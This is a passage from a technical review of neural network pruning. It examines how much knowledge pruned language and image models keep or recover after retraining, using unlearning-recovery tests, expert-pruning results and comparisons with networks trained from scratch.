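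$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year were 1949, and the model had learned that instead, the weights after complete unlearning would be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training.

By this standard, pruning probably removes very few facts completely, because the surviving weights likely hold some trace of most of them. Whether retraining can use those traces matters more in practice.

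To distinguish old knowledge from knowledge taught again, Deeb and Roger collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four-fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth, which it can't learn from the facts used in retraining.

They ran this on Llama 3 8B with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured recovery as

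$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the tested facts. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method they evaluated, as long as the method left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the "forgotten" knowledge was still there.

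The recovery rate isn't adjusted for guessing. On four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, so if the original model scored 80%, the recovery rate would be about 31% instead of zero. Even so, 88% is far above what guessing could produce.

Two further experiments support the method. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays and trained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the others, close to guessing, so training on some birthdays doesn't teach the model the rest. They also deliberately hid birthdays in a model by teaching them with training on only the first half of the layers, then suppressing them with training on only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and training on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

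The method can show that knowledge survived, but not that it is gone. If a model stored each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining it on some facts wouldn't recover the others, even if they had survived.

This limitation may matter more for pruning than for unlearning. An unlearning method can suppress a whole subject, so training on part of the subject can restore all of it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a similar case, in which training on new facts hides all the old ones through a single shared shift, and the old facts return when the shift disappears. That result comes from a deliberately extreme model, and the effect is probably weaker on real data. Pruning might instead damage each fact in a different way. The success of bias and normalization repairs suggests that much of the damage is shared, but nobody has measured how much of this shared damage affects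 individual facts.

### What damaged networks recover without practice

No published study appears to have applied Deeb and Roger's design to a pruned language model, but Hinton and Sejnowski ran a similar experiment in 1986. They damaged a small network that had learned to connect written words with meanings, then retrained it on only some of the pairs.

cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* re-creates the experiment with 20 random pairs. After training, it sets half of the network's weights to zero at random and retrains the network on 18 pairs. Accuracy on the other two partly returns, although nothing in the 18 pairs says anything about them.

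When a damaged network practises some items again, it may also get better at the others, either by recovering what it originally learned or by generalizing from a pattern in the practised items, which doesn't depend on the original learning. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* separates these two effects. In networks with at least one layer between input and output, recovery occurred even without generalization. Where recovery was stronger, the weights had moved further back towards their values before the damage.

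The location of the damage also matters. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) retrained a damaged reading network and found that improvement on words left out of the retraining varied a lot with which part he had damaged. Whether a pruned network recovers old knowledge or is taught it again therefore probably depends on the pruning method.

The closest work on pruned language models leaves whole kinds of data out of retraining, rather than single facts. Salim and colleagues retrained pruned Llama models on either general instructions or school mathematics problems. General instructions raised the overall average by 1.0 points and mathematics problems by 0.5, and general instructions did slightly better even on the mathematics test. This suggests that some mathematical ability survived pruning and returned once the model could respond properly again. But the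 gains are tiny, and the retraining used a larger teacher model from another family, which could have supplied new knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with heavier pruning. They removed 9 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and retrained it on math, code and general prompts, using the same kind of self-distillation as Liu and colleagues. Then they repeated the run without one kind of prompt, keeping the total number the same.

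| Retraining prompts | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned parent | 88.1 | 75.0 |
| Pruned, no retraining | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| All three kinds | 62.7 | 43.9 |
| No mathematics | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| No code | 58.5 | 0.6 |

When fine-tuning left out mathematics prompts, the mathematics score hardly recovered, and code did even worse without code prompts. If the remaining layers still held these skills and the model had only lost a general ability to respond, fine-tuning on other subjects should have restored more of them. The layers may still have retained the skills, though, since recovering a skill might require training on that skill.

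Zhang and colleagues also trained the same pruned model without the parent's probabilities, using only mathematics and code prompts and rewarding it for correct results. Rewards can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes produces. Two standard reward methods left the GSM8K score below 1%, while distillation on the same prompts reached 58.7%. In a pruned model with twice as many weights, the better reward method reached 14.8% and distillation 76.9%. The parent's guidance therefore accounted for nearly all of the smaller model's recovery and most of the larger one's. It may have taught the skill again or helped the models use remnants of it that they couldn't use alone.

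Zhang and colleagues claim that pruning only makes correct answers less likely. Their evidence is a model that had lost four layers and could still solve most school mathematics problems given enough attempts. The model that had lost nine layers could hardly solve any until it had help from the parent model, so the evidence that it retained the skill is much weaker.

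## Which kinds of knowledge are hardest to get back?

A pruned model's average score can recover while some of its knowledge stays lost. In language models, the ability to work with material in the prompt, as in summarising a text, tends to survive pruning best and recover most fully. Facts the model has to recall from its weights are easier to lose and slower to return.

### Unusual images

The first detailed evidence that pruning causes uneven loss of knowledge came from image networks. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several sparsities. They gradually removed the smallest-magnitude weights during training, so the remaining weights could adjust after each removal without a separate fine-tuning stage.

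| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly (of 1,000) | Images with a changed prediction (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as unevenly affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. At 50% sparsity, average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but 170 classes were unevenly affected. Some of these did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains. An image counts as changed if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones.

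The counts at low sparsity are partly noise. The statistical test would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so a count of 68 is weak evidence of an effect. Storing the weights in 16 bits hardly affected accuracy, yet it changed the prediction on 2,019 images, which is more than pruning to 30% sparsity did. Many of these images must be borderline cases, where almost any change to the network would change the prediction.

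Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images to find out what the affected ones had in common. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The official label was wrong or couldn't be determined from the picture for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The unpruned network got only 40% of the affected images right. Pruning therefore did most harm where the unpruned network was already weak, and some of what looks like forgetting is a different guess about a picture with no clear answer.

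The difficulty of the whole task mattered too. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, pruning to 90% sparsity affected two classes disproportionately. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the network still had enough weights for this simpler task.

### Recalling a fact or reading it in the prompt

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* measures recall of facts from training separately from the use of information in the prompt, two abilities that ordinary tests mix together. The experiments used OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, pruned with SparseGPT and not retrained. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the unpruned models' accuracy.

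| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Answer other factual questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Answer trivia questions with a helpful passage (TriviaQA) | 50% |
| Answer search queries with a helpful passage (NaturalQuestions) | 60% |
| Learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Give a passage's invented answer instead of the true one (DissentQA) | 70% |

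The two TriviaQA rows are the closest comparison because their questions come from the same collection. With a passage containing the answer, the models could lose half of their weights before accuracy dropped noticeably, compared with less than a third without the passage.

The last row tests whether a model can override what it learned in training. Pruning may even make this easier, since a fact the model can no longer recall doesn't interfere with the invented answer. The 70% limit therefore probably overstates how well the ability to read survives pruning.

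Smaller models trained separately, without pruning, showed the same pattern. Reducing model size by more than 30% hurt recall, but reducing it by 60–70% preserved most of the ability to use the prompt. Recall may therefore depend on size itself, which would make sense if each weight can store only a limited amount of factual information.

These limits show which ability pruning damages first, but not which is hardest to restore, because the models weren't retrained. Retraining can bring back some recall. LoRA raised the TriviaQA score of Hoang and colleagues' pruned LLaMA-7B by 4.4 points, whether the facts had been displaced or had to be learned again.

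### Do small weights hold what hard tasks need?

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that a language model's smallest weights, which magnitude pruning removes first, carry knowledge needed for difficult tasks. They argue that fine-tuning can't restore this knowledge once those weights are gone. The title refers to the genome, much of which biologists once dismissed as junk before finding that parts of it have important functions.

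For the first part, they varied difficulty in several ways. One measure was how far a model trails humans:

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{\text{human score} - \text{model score}}{\text{human score}}$$

For the language model Vicuna-13B, this gives 18% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), 38% on HellaSwag and 60% on OpenBookQA (elementary science). Pruning reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On another test, MMLU, the smaller Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights with no drop in accuracy if the prompt included five worked examples, but not without them.

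Some of the pattern may come from how Yin and colleagues measured the damage. They divided the drop in accuracy by the parent's accuracy, and in one test they made questions harder by offering four answers instead of two. Suppose a parent scores 80% on both versions and pruning reduces it to guessing. Its accuracy falls to 50% with two answers, a loss of 38%, and to 25% with four, a loss of 69%. The model has lost all its knowledge in both cases, but the measured loss is almost twice as large on the harder version.

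The pattern also appeared with SparseGPT and Wanda, which don't choose weights by size alone. So it may be a general effect of pruning on hard tasks, rather than specific to removing small weights.

The second part of the hypothesis rests on a better experiment. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, in four ways:

| Version | Small weights before fine-tuning | Can they change? |
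|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Original trained values | Yes |
| Frozen | Original trained values | No |
| Pruned with a fixed mask | Zero | No |
| Pruned with regrowth | Zero | Yes, gradually |

The two versions that kept the original values did better than the two that started from zero. The second and third versions give an especially clear comparison because both train only the larger weights. Freezing 90% of the weights caused no loss on easier tasks, such as SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. On harder tasks, including questions that need common sense, up to 70% could stay frozen with no visible loss. Keeping the small weights' original values therefore mattered much more than being able to train them.

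However, this doesn't mean the loss is irreparable. Each network trained on data for one task at a time, and Yin and colleagues don't say for how long. Training on film reviews, for example, is unlikely to restore what a network learned from a large, varied collection of text. For pruned BERT, Mishra and colleagues had to go back to training on broad text.

The problem with the word is clearest in the version with regrowth. That network could use as many weights as its parent, so retraining it on all of the parent's training data should produce a similarly good model. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on one task is a poor substitute for the original training.

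Yin and colleagues also tried to explain why fine-tuning fails. They measured the loss at mixtures of the fine-tuned dense weights, $\theta_d$, and the fine-tuned pruned weights, $\theta_s$, using $\alpha\theta_s + (1-\alpha)\theta_d$ with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The loss stayed nearly level on tasks they classed as easy but rose along the way on harder ones, which suggests a barrier that small training steps may not cross. However, their classification is inconsistent. They treat RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, as easier than QNLI, which tests whether a text answers a question, but their own comparison with humans ranks RTE as harder.

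### Following instructions

Salim and colleagues appear to contradict the finding that factual recall fails early. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing attention heads and feed-forward channels. With 30% removed, the model's score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model largely lost the ability to write output in a required data format. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell more slowly and were still more than half their original values at 50% pruning.

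The two studies test different abilities, however. TriviaQA without a passage requires a model to produce the fact. Most of Salim and colleagues' knowledge tests only require it to rate the right answer above a few others, which pruned models can often do for facts they no longer produce. Using information in the prompt also differs from following instructions. An answer found in a passage takes only a few words, in a format the prompt demonstrates, whereas IFEval requires a complete response that meets every condition in the request. A pruned model can therefore do well at reading and multiple choice but badly at recalling facts and following instructions.

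Correct guesses on multiple-choice tests also make knowledge look more durable than it is. In one series from Salim and colleagues' wider set of experiments on pruned Llama models, 30% pruning lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 76.4% to 53.2% and the average on two multiple-choice knowledge tests from 54.5% to 36.8%. Both scores stayed at roughly 70% of their original level. But guessing would score about 25% on the knowledge tests, so the model kept only 40% of its advantage over guessing. By that measure, knowledge fell faster than instruction-following, although a bad answer can sometimes satisfy an instruction by luck too.

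Retraining helped instruction-following more. The next table shows results for a model with 40% of its units removed, which Salim and colleagues then retrained on either general instructions or school mathematics problems.

| | IFEval | Knowledge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 76.4 | 54.5 | 72.3 |
| Pruned | 37.7 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| Retrained on instructions | 47.4 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| Retrained on mathematics | 40.7 | 33.6 | 36.5 |

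Retraining on general instructions recovered a quarter of the lost IFEval score, but neither dataset noticeably improved knowledge or mathematics. This was one of the better cases. When the units to remove were chosen using passages from books, retraining on the same instructions did not change the IFEval score at 40% pruning. Each figure comes from a single run, and the retraining used only 1.5 million tokens from each dataset. The results show which abilities return quickly, but more training might have restored knowledge as well.

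Salim and colleagues attribute much of the lost mathematics score to answers that no longer make sense. One pruned model, asked for a person's age, kept adding threes until it reached a wrong total. At 50% pruning, such answers made up 27% of all answers on GSM8K, compared with 0.3% for the parent, but only 30% of the failures. The other 70% were coherent but wrong, so restoring coherence would fix less than half of the problem.

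### Summaries return, answers to questions don't

Zhang and colleagues used far more retraining and measured recovery on written answers. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 9 of its 36 layers removed, on mathematics, code and four kinds of open-ended writing. Another language model, GPT-5.5, graded the open-ended writing from 1 to 10. The last column shows the share of lost points the model regained after three passes through the retraining prompts.

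| Task | Parent | Pruned | 1 pass | 3 passes | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 8.86 | 1.06 | 7.94 | 8.15 | 91% |
| General requests (Alpaca) | 6.64 | 1.14 | 4.68 | 5.14 | 73% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 6.95 | 1.09 | 4.28 | 4.89 | 65% |
| Answering questions | 4.38 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 2.21 | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.1% | 1.1% | 62.7% | 72.7% | 82% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 89.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 55.2% | 61% |
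| Code (HumanEval) | 75.0% | 0.0% | 43.9% | 54.3% | 72% |

Summarising recovered almost completely, while question answering recovered least and stopped improving after the second pass. Mathematics and code kept improving. A summary uses text from the prompt, whereas answering a question usually draws more on stored facts, so the result is consistent with recall being harder to recover than reading.

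The gap between summarising and question answering remained when the retraining prompts covered only mathematics and code. The model regained 56% of the points it had lost on summarising and 15% of those it had lost on question answering. These prompts teach little about summarising, so the pruned model had probably kept much of that ability and needed only general retraining to use it.

The pruning method also mattered. When 29.5% of the weights were cut by narrowing each layer instead of removing layers, the model could still summarise fairly well before any retraining, scoring 6.95 compared with the unpruned model's 8.76. But its score for answering questions fell from 4.34 to 1.30.

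The retraining may have been a poor way to restore facts, though. Its prompts covered mathematics, code and general instructions. The parent's probabilities for the pruned model's own answers can also supply only facts related to those answers. Retraining on a large encyclopedia might have closed more of the gap.

### Keeping code and losing the rest

Which knowledge survives pruning depends partly on the sample used to choose what to remove. Salim and colleagues removed 10% of a model's units, choosing them with either 32 passages from books or 32 mathematics problems. The model's GSM8K score fell from 72.3% to 18.7% when they used the book passages, but only to 70.8% when they used the mathematics problems. After retraining on mathematics, the model pruned using book passages scored even lower, at 15.6%.

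Engineers use this effect deliberately in mixture-of-experts models, by keeping the experts that matter for one job. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced a widely studied way to choose them. The component that picks the experts for each token, called the router, also sets how much each one's output counts. REAP scores expert $j$ as

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\|f_j(x)\|_2$$

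where $X_j$ is the set of tokens in the sample for which the router selects the expert, $f_j(x)$ is the expert's output and $g_j(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. Averaging over only those tokens protects experts that the router selects rarely but relies on heavily. It can't protect an expert whose subject is missing from the sample.

Lasby and colleagues removed half of the experts from several models and did no retraining. They mostly used programming data to choose which experts to remove. The table gives average scores before and after the removal.

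| Model | Coding | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8 → 54.1 | 72.1 → 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 → 51.5 | 74.7 → 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 → 61.9 | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 → 62.4 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

Qwen3-30B kept nearly all of its coding ability while losing over 20 points on general multiple-choice tests, some of which cover factual knowledge. Using programming data to choose the experts doesn't explain most of that loss, because multiple-choice scores were only slightly better when Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead. With web text, coding scores collapsed, falling to zero for several models. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning (2026)* reports a similar tradeoff, in which mathematics text gave the best mathematics score and web text the best MMLU score.

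In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) used 128 biomedical examples to choose which experts to keep in four models. With half its experts removed, Qwen3.6-35B kept nearly all its performance on biomedical writing and extraction tasks. Outside medicine, general ability and the factual accuracy of summaries deteriorated quickly. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not retrain the models, so their results measure what was lost before any retraining.

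Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, did retrain a pruned model. Jha used REAP and a sample of 70% programming and 30% general text to remove half of the experts from the same Qwen3.6 model. Its score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, barely changed, going from 89.0% to 89.6%. Perplexity rose from 5.38 to 5.49 on code and from 5.20 to 12.00 on general conversation. The model also lost some coding ability, as its score on a second coding test fell by 4.5 points.

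With three-quarters of the experts removed, general perplexity reached 30.9 and the HumanEval+ score fell to 78.7%. Jha then trained the model on the parent's answers to 1,863 prompts from the same mixture of programming and general requests. He froze the remaining experts and trained only the router and other shared parts, which make up 0.86% of the weights. General perplexity dropped to 9.4 and the HumanEval+ score rose to 84.1%.

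A repair this small suggests that much of the general damage came from poor coordination between the surviving parts, not from missing knowledge. But perplexity is weak evidence of factual knowledge. In another of Jha's experiments, a version that kept a random half of the experts had a perplexity of 4.82 on code, better than the parent's, yet solved only 31% of the HumanEval+ problems. The retrained model may likewise have regained the parent's way of writing but not its knowledge, and Jha didn't test its recall of facts.

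## Does the same small network do as well when trained from scratch?

A pruned network's score after fine-tuning depends on both the weights it inherited from its parent and the fine-tuning itself. To separate the two effects, researchers keep the pruned network's shape or mask, replace its surviving weights with random values, and train it from there. If this network matches the fine-tuned one, the inherited weights weren't needed to reach that score. If it does worse despite ample training, the inherited weights probably contributed something that the training data didn't easily supply.

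Comparing the fine-tuned network with the same small network trained from scratch is the most direct test of whether the inherited weights help. If the two perform equally well, this shows only that training could replace what the fine-tuned network inherited. The fine-tuned network may still have kept most of the parent's knowledge, while the other network learned the same things from data.

The outcome also depends on how much training the randomly initialized network gets. A fine-tuned network benefits from its parent's training as well as its own fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement among researchers arises because some give the random network only as much training as the pruned one got after pruning, while others give it as much as the parent and the pruned network got together.

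### Image networks that started again

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, trained pruned image classifiers from random weights on two budgets. Scratch-E trains the small network for as many epochs as its parent. Scratch-B uses about as much computation as the parent's training, so a network that needs half the computation per epoch trains for twice as many epochs. On ImageNet, they never more than doubled the number of epochs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the inherited weights for 40 epochs on the CIFAR datasets or 20 on ImageNet, at the lowest learning rate used in the parent's training.

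The table gives accuracy in percent for five networks after structured pruning. The letters A and B mark versions that had different sets of filters removed.

| Pruned network | Data | Parent | Fine-tuned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-A | CIFAR-10 | 93.63 | 93.41 | 93.62 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-110-B | CIFAR-10 | 93.14 | 92.69 | 92.89 | 93.60 |
| ResNet-34-A | ImageNet | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
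| ResNet-34-B | ImageNet | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |
| VGG-11, half the channels | ImageNet | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |

The networks trained from random weights did better than the fine-tuned ones in every row, though often by only a few tenths of a point. Liu and colleagues got similar results with the other structured methods they tried. In these structured networks, resetting the weights to the parent's starting values worked no better than using new random ones.

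VGG-Tiny, a heavily pruned network that needs only a fifteenth of its parent's calculations, shows how much the training budget matters. After fine-tuning, it was 11.6 points less accurate than its parent. With Scratch-E it was 14.4 points less accurate, but Scratch-B, which trains for twice as many epochs, did as well as fine-tuning.

### What the shape contributes

If the values don't matter, pruning might still be useful for finding a good shape. Liu and colleagues argue that this is what some pruning methods really do. These methods compare channels across the whole network and remove more from some layers than from others, so the resulting shape depends on what the parent learned. When an engineer instead decides in advance to remove half the channels from every layer, the shape contains nothing learned from the parent.

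To test whether the shape found by pruning mattered, they trained two kinds of small network from random values. One kind had the number of channels that pruning had left in each layer, and the other had the same share of channels removed from every layer. In VGG networks, the shapes found by pruning matched the accuracy of the uniform ones with a fifth of the weights. In several ResNets and DenseNets (another family of image classifiers), they were hardly better than the uniform ones, probably because pruning had removed similar shares of channels from each part of the network.

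The pattern in VGG was very consistent. When the researchers pruned 60% of VGG-16's channels, the second to sixth layers kept almost all of theirs, while some later layers went from 512 channels to about 50. The researchers also used these proportions to design a larger VGG network for a different dataset, and they worked well there too. Pruning can therefore provide useful information about how many channels each layer needs, even when the small network keeps none of the original weights.

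### Scattered weights are harder to replace

Unstructured pruning gave a different result on ImageNet. The table again shows accuracy from Liu and colleagues, who pruned individual weights by magnitude.

| Network | Sparsity | Fine-tuned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 73.68 | 72.75 | 74.02 |
| VGG-16 | 60% | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.06 | 74.77 | 75.70 |
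| ResNet-50 | 60% | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

Scratch-B did better than fine-tuning in only one of the four cases, and with ResNet-50 at 60% sparsity it was 1.2 points worse. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, networks trained from random weights usually matched fine-tuned ones up to 80% sparsity. At 95%, which method did better depended on the network.

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the test to sparsities from 50% to 98%. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which they trained to translate English into German. They pruned each network by magnitude during training and saved the final mask. Then they assigned random weights to the connections kept by each mask and trained the resulting network several times.

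The random networks never matched the pruned ones. Doubling the training steps helped but didn't close the gap, which widened as sparsity increased. Gale and colleagues think the ties in the earlier unstructured experiments came from low sparsity and fairly easy tasks. They limit their conclusion to unstructured pruning because the earlier work had given strong evidence that removing whole channels is different.

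These experiments show that the mask alone isn't enough, but not that networks trained from scratch do worse because they lack knowledge. The pruned networks had many more weights early in training, and weights that had been set to zero could return, which may have led them to better solutions. A randomly initialized network confined to a fixed, scattered mask may also train badly, a problem that *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019) investigates.

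### A better schedule changes the winner

The fine-tuned networks in the structured comparison were at a disadvantage because they trained only briefly, at a small, constant learning rate. Renda and colleagues' rewinding experiments showed how much accuracy such a schedule can fail to recover. *Dynamical Isometry* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the ImageNet comparison with other schedules. Its unpruned ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 73.23%.

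| Training | ResNet-34-A | ResNet-34-B |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 120 epochs | 73.62 | 73.33 |
| Fine-tuned 20 epochs, constant rate of 0.001 | 72.91 | 72.50 |
| Fine-tuned 90 epochs, constant rate of 0.001 | 72.94 | 72.58 |
| Fine-tuned 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.001 | 73.88 | 73.61 |
| Fine-tuned 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.01 | 73.88 | 73.67 |

Training from scratch did better than fine-tuning with the original schedule, but fine-tuning did better by about 0.3 points with a falling learning rate. Nearly all of the gain came from lowering the rate during training, since extra epochs at a constant rate and a larger starting rate each made almost no difference.

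Wang and colleagues then pruned ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at six levels, removing from 10% to 95% of the filters. With the better of two schedules, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 11 of 12 cases. It led by 0.3 to 0.8 points with up to 70% of the filters removed, and by 1.6 to 2.8 points in three of the four cases with more removed. In the fourth, ResNet-18 with 90% removed, training from scratch won by 3.7 points, a larger margin than fine-tuning had in any other case.

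They also reran a 2018 CIFAR-10 study by Crowley and colleagues that had questioned the value of pruning. In the original study, the best network trained from scratch with about half a million weights reached 93.7% accuracy, while one pruned network of the same size reached 92.6%. In the rerun, the pruned network reached 94.3% after fine-tuning with a learning rate that started higher and then fell.

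So the inherited values were useful, at least for someone who already had a trained parent. The results are less informative about whether it's worth training a parent in order to prune it. Removing half of ResNet-34's filters eliminates 48% of its calculations, so an epoch of the pruned network takes about 0.52 times the computation of a full-size epoch. If the parent trained for 90 epochs, the pruning route takes the computation of 90 + 90 × 0.52, or about 137, full-size epochs. The 120 epochs from scratch take only about 62. The pruning route did 0.6 points better, but with more than twice the computation.

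### Why pruned networks need so much retraining

Wang and colleagues explain the need for a better schedule by dynamical isometry. A network has this property if small changes in its input neither grow nor shrink much on their way to the output. Mathematically, one takes the Jacobian matrix, which records how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$ measure how much the network stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. Dynamical isometry means that they are all close to 1, and the researchers track their average:

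$$\bar S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i$$

If each of seven layers shrinks changes in its input to 80% of their size, the network's output changes only $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$ times as much as its input. The error signal that training sends back through the layers shrinks in the same way, so the early layers learn slowly.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, removing more of a network lowered its average singular value further, and fine-tuning gradually raised it again. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar damage in networks pruned before training.

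To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues used a seven-layer network with no nonlinear steps, because only such a network can have exact dynamical isometry. They removed 80% of its neurons. After 90 epochs of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001, its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 92.8% for the parent. Training for 900 epochs brought it to 92.5%. They then tried repairing the pruned network before fine-tuning, by splitting each layer's weight matrix into $W = QR$, where $Q$ preserves the length of any signal it acts on, and replacing $W$ with $Q$ (after adjusting some signs). The repaired network matched the parent after only 90 epochs.

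This supports dynamical isometry as a reason for slow retraining, but it doesn't show that the inherited weights contained useful knowledge. With 90% of the neurons removed, the repaired network reached about 92.7%, no better than the 92.8% reached by a network trained from scratch. The repair also helped in only one of three networks that had nonlinear steps, convolutions or both, so the explanation is less certain for the networks people use in practice.

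### A small language model for 3% of the computation

Starting from a larger model's weights is much more valuable for a language model, because training one is expensive. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, pruned Meta's LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 and 1.3 billion weights. They chose the final shape in advance, then used 0.4 billion tokens of text to learn which layers, heads and channels to keep. Retraining took another 50 billion tokens.

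They compared the results with those of public models that other groups had trained from scratch. Natural Questions, one of the 11 tests in the average, measures recall of facts.

| Model | Training text | Average score | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 50 billion tokens after pruning | 56.7 | 16.5 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 | 1 trillion | 55.7 | 17.1 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B-v1 | 1 trillion | 55.1 | 18.6 |
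| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 50 billion tokens after pruning | 51.0 | 9.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 trillion | 50.0 | 12.1 |

Xia and colleagues say that their method needs only 3% of the computation of training such a model from scratch. This figure leaves out the parent, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

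By this estimate, training LLaMA2-7B took about $8 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, and OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 took about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$. Pruning therefore takes very little compute if someone else has already trained the parent, but about five times as much as training OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 if one has to train the parent too.

The researchers answer this objection with TinyLlama, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, more than the parent and the pruned model together, and still did slightly worse than Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. They see this as strong evidence that pruning is intrinsically more efficient. Pruning may well use text more efficiently, but training TinyLlama took only about a quarter as much computation as the pruning route, counting the parent's training. The models also learned from different text, so better data could explain some of the difference in performance.

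The pruned models had better average scores, but the models trained from scratch in the table scored higher on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall. This fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues that performance on factual questions recovers poorly after pruning, although differences in the training text could again explain the result.

An experiment with Pythia, a family of models with public training data, avoids that problem. Xia and colleagues pruned a Pythia model from 410 million weights to 160 million. The ordinary Pythia-160M scored 43.6% after training on 300 billion tokens. The pruned model scored 43.5% after retraining on 10 billion tokens of the same collection, and 45.8% after 33 billion. When the researchers also gave the ordinary model extra training, it started ahead of the pruned one but ended behind. They call these results preliminary.

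The head start also varied with the kind of text. Xia and colleagues used the losses of larger LLaMA2 models to predict how well a 1.3-billion-weight version would do if trained from scratch. After retraining, their pruned model did better than this prediction on computer code from GitHub but worse on C4, a collection of web text. They suggest that pruning keeps more knowledge of small, predictable kinds of text than of large, varied ones. They therefore adjusted the mix of text during retraining, and C4's share rose from 15% to 49%.

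### Giving both networks the same text

Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2026 by training the parent network themselves. They trained a network with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens of web text, pruned it by about half with six methods, and retrained each result on 50 billion new tokens. They also trained every pruned shape from random weights, once on the same 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. They used short trials to choose the learning rate for each experiment, so a poor training schedule is less likely to have determined which network did better.

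The table gives average accuracy on eight tests, followed by perplexity on Wikipedia text. The "Pruned" scores are from after retraining. The Minitron methods remove whole layers or make every layer narrower. Xu and colleagues used FLAP and Sheared LLaMA for other kinds of structured pruning.

| Method | Accuracy: scratch, 50B | Accuracy: pruned | Accuracy: scratch, 250B | Perplexity: scratch, 50B | Perplexity: pruned | Perplexity: scratch, 250B |
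|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 10.77 | 9.41 | 9.01 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 11.17 | 9.01 | 8.69 |
| FLAP | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 11.34 | 7.97 | 8.82 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 11.28 | 8.63 | 8.85 |
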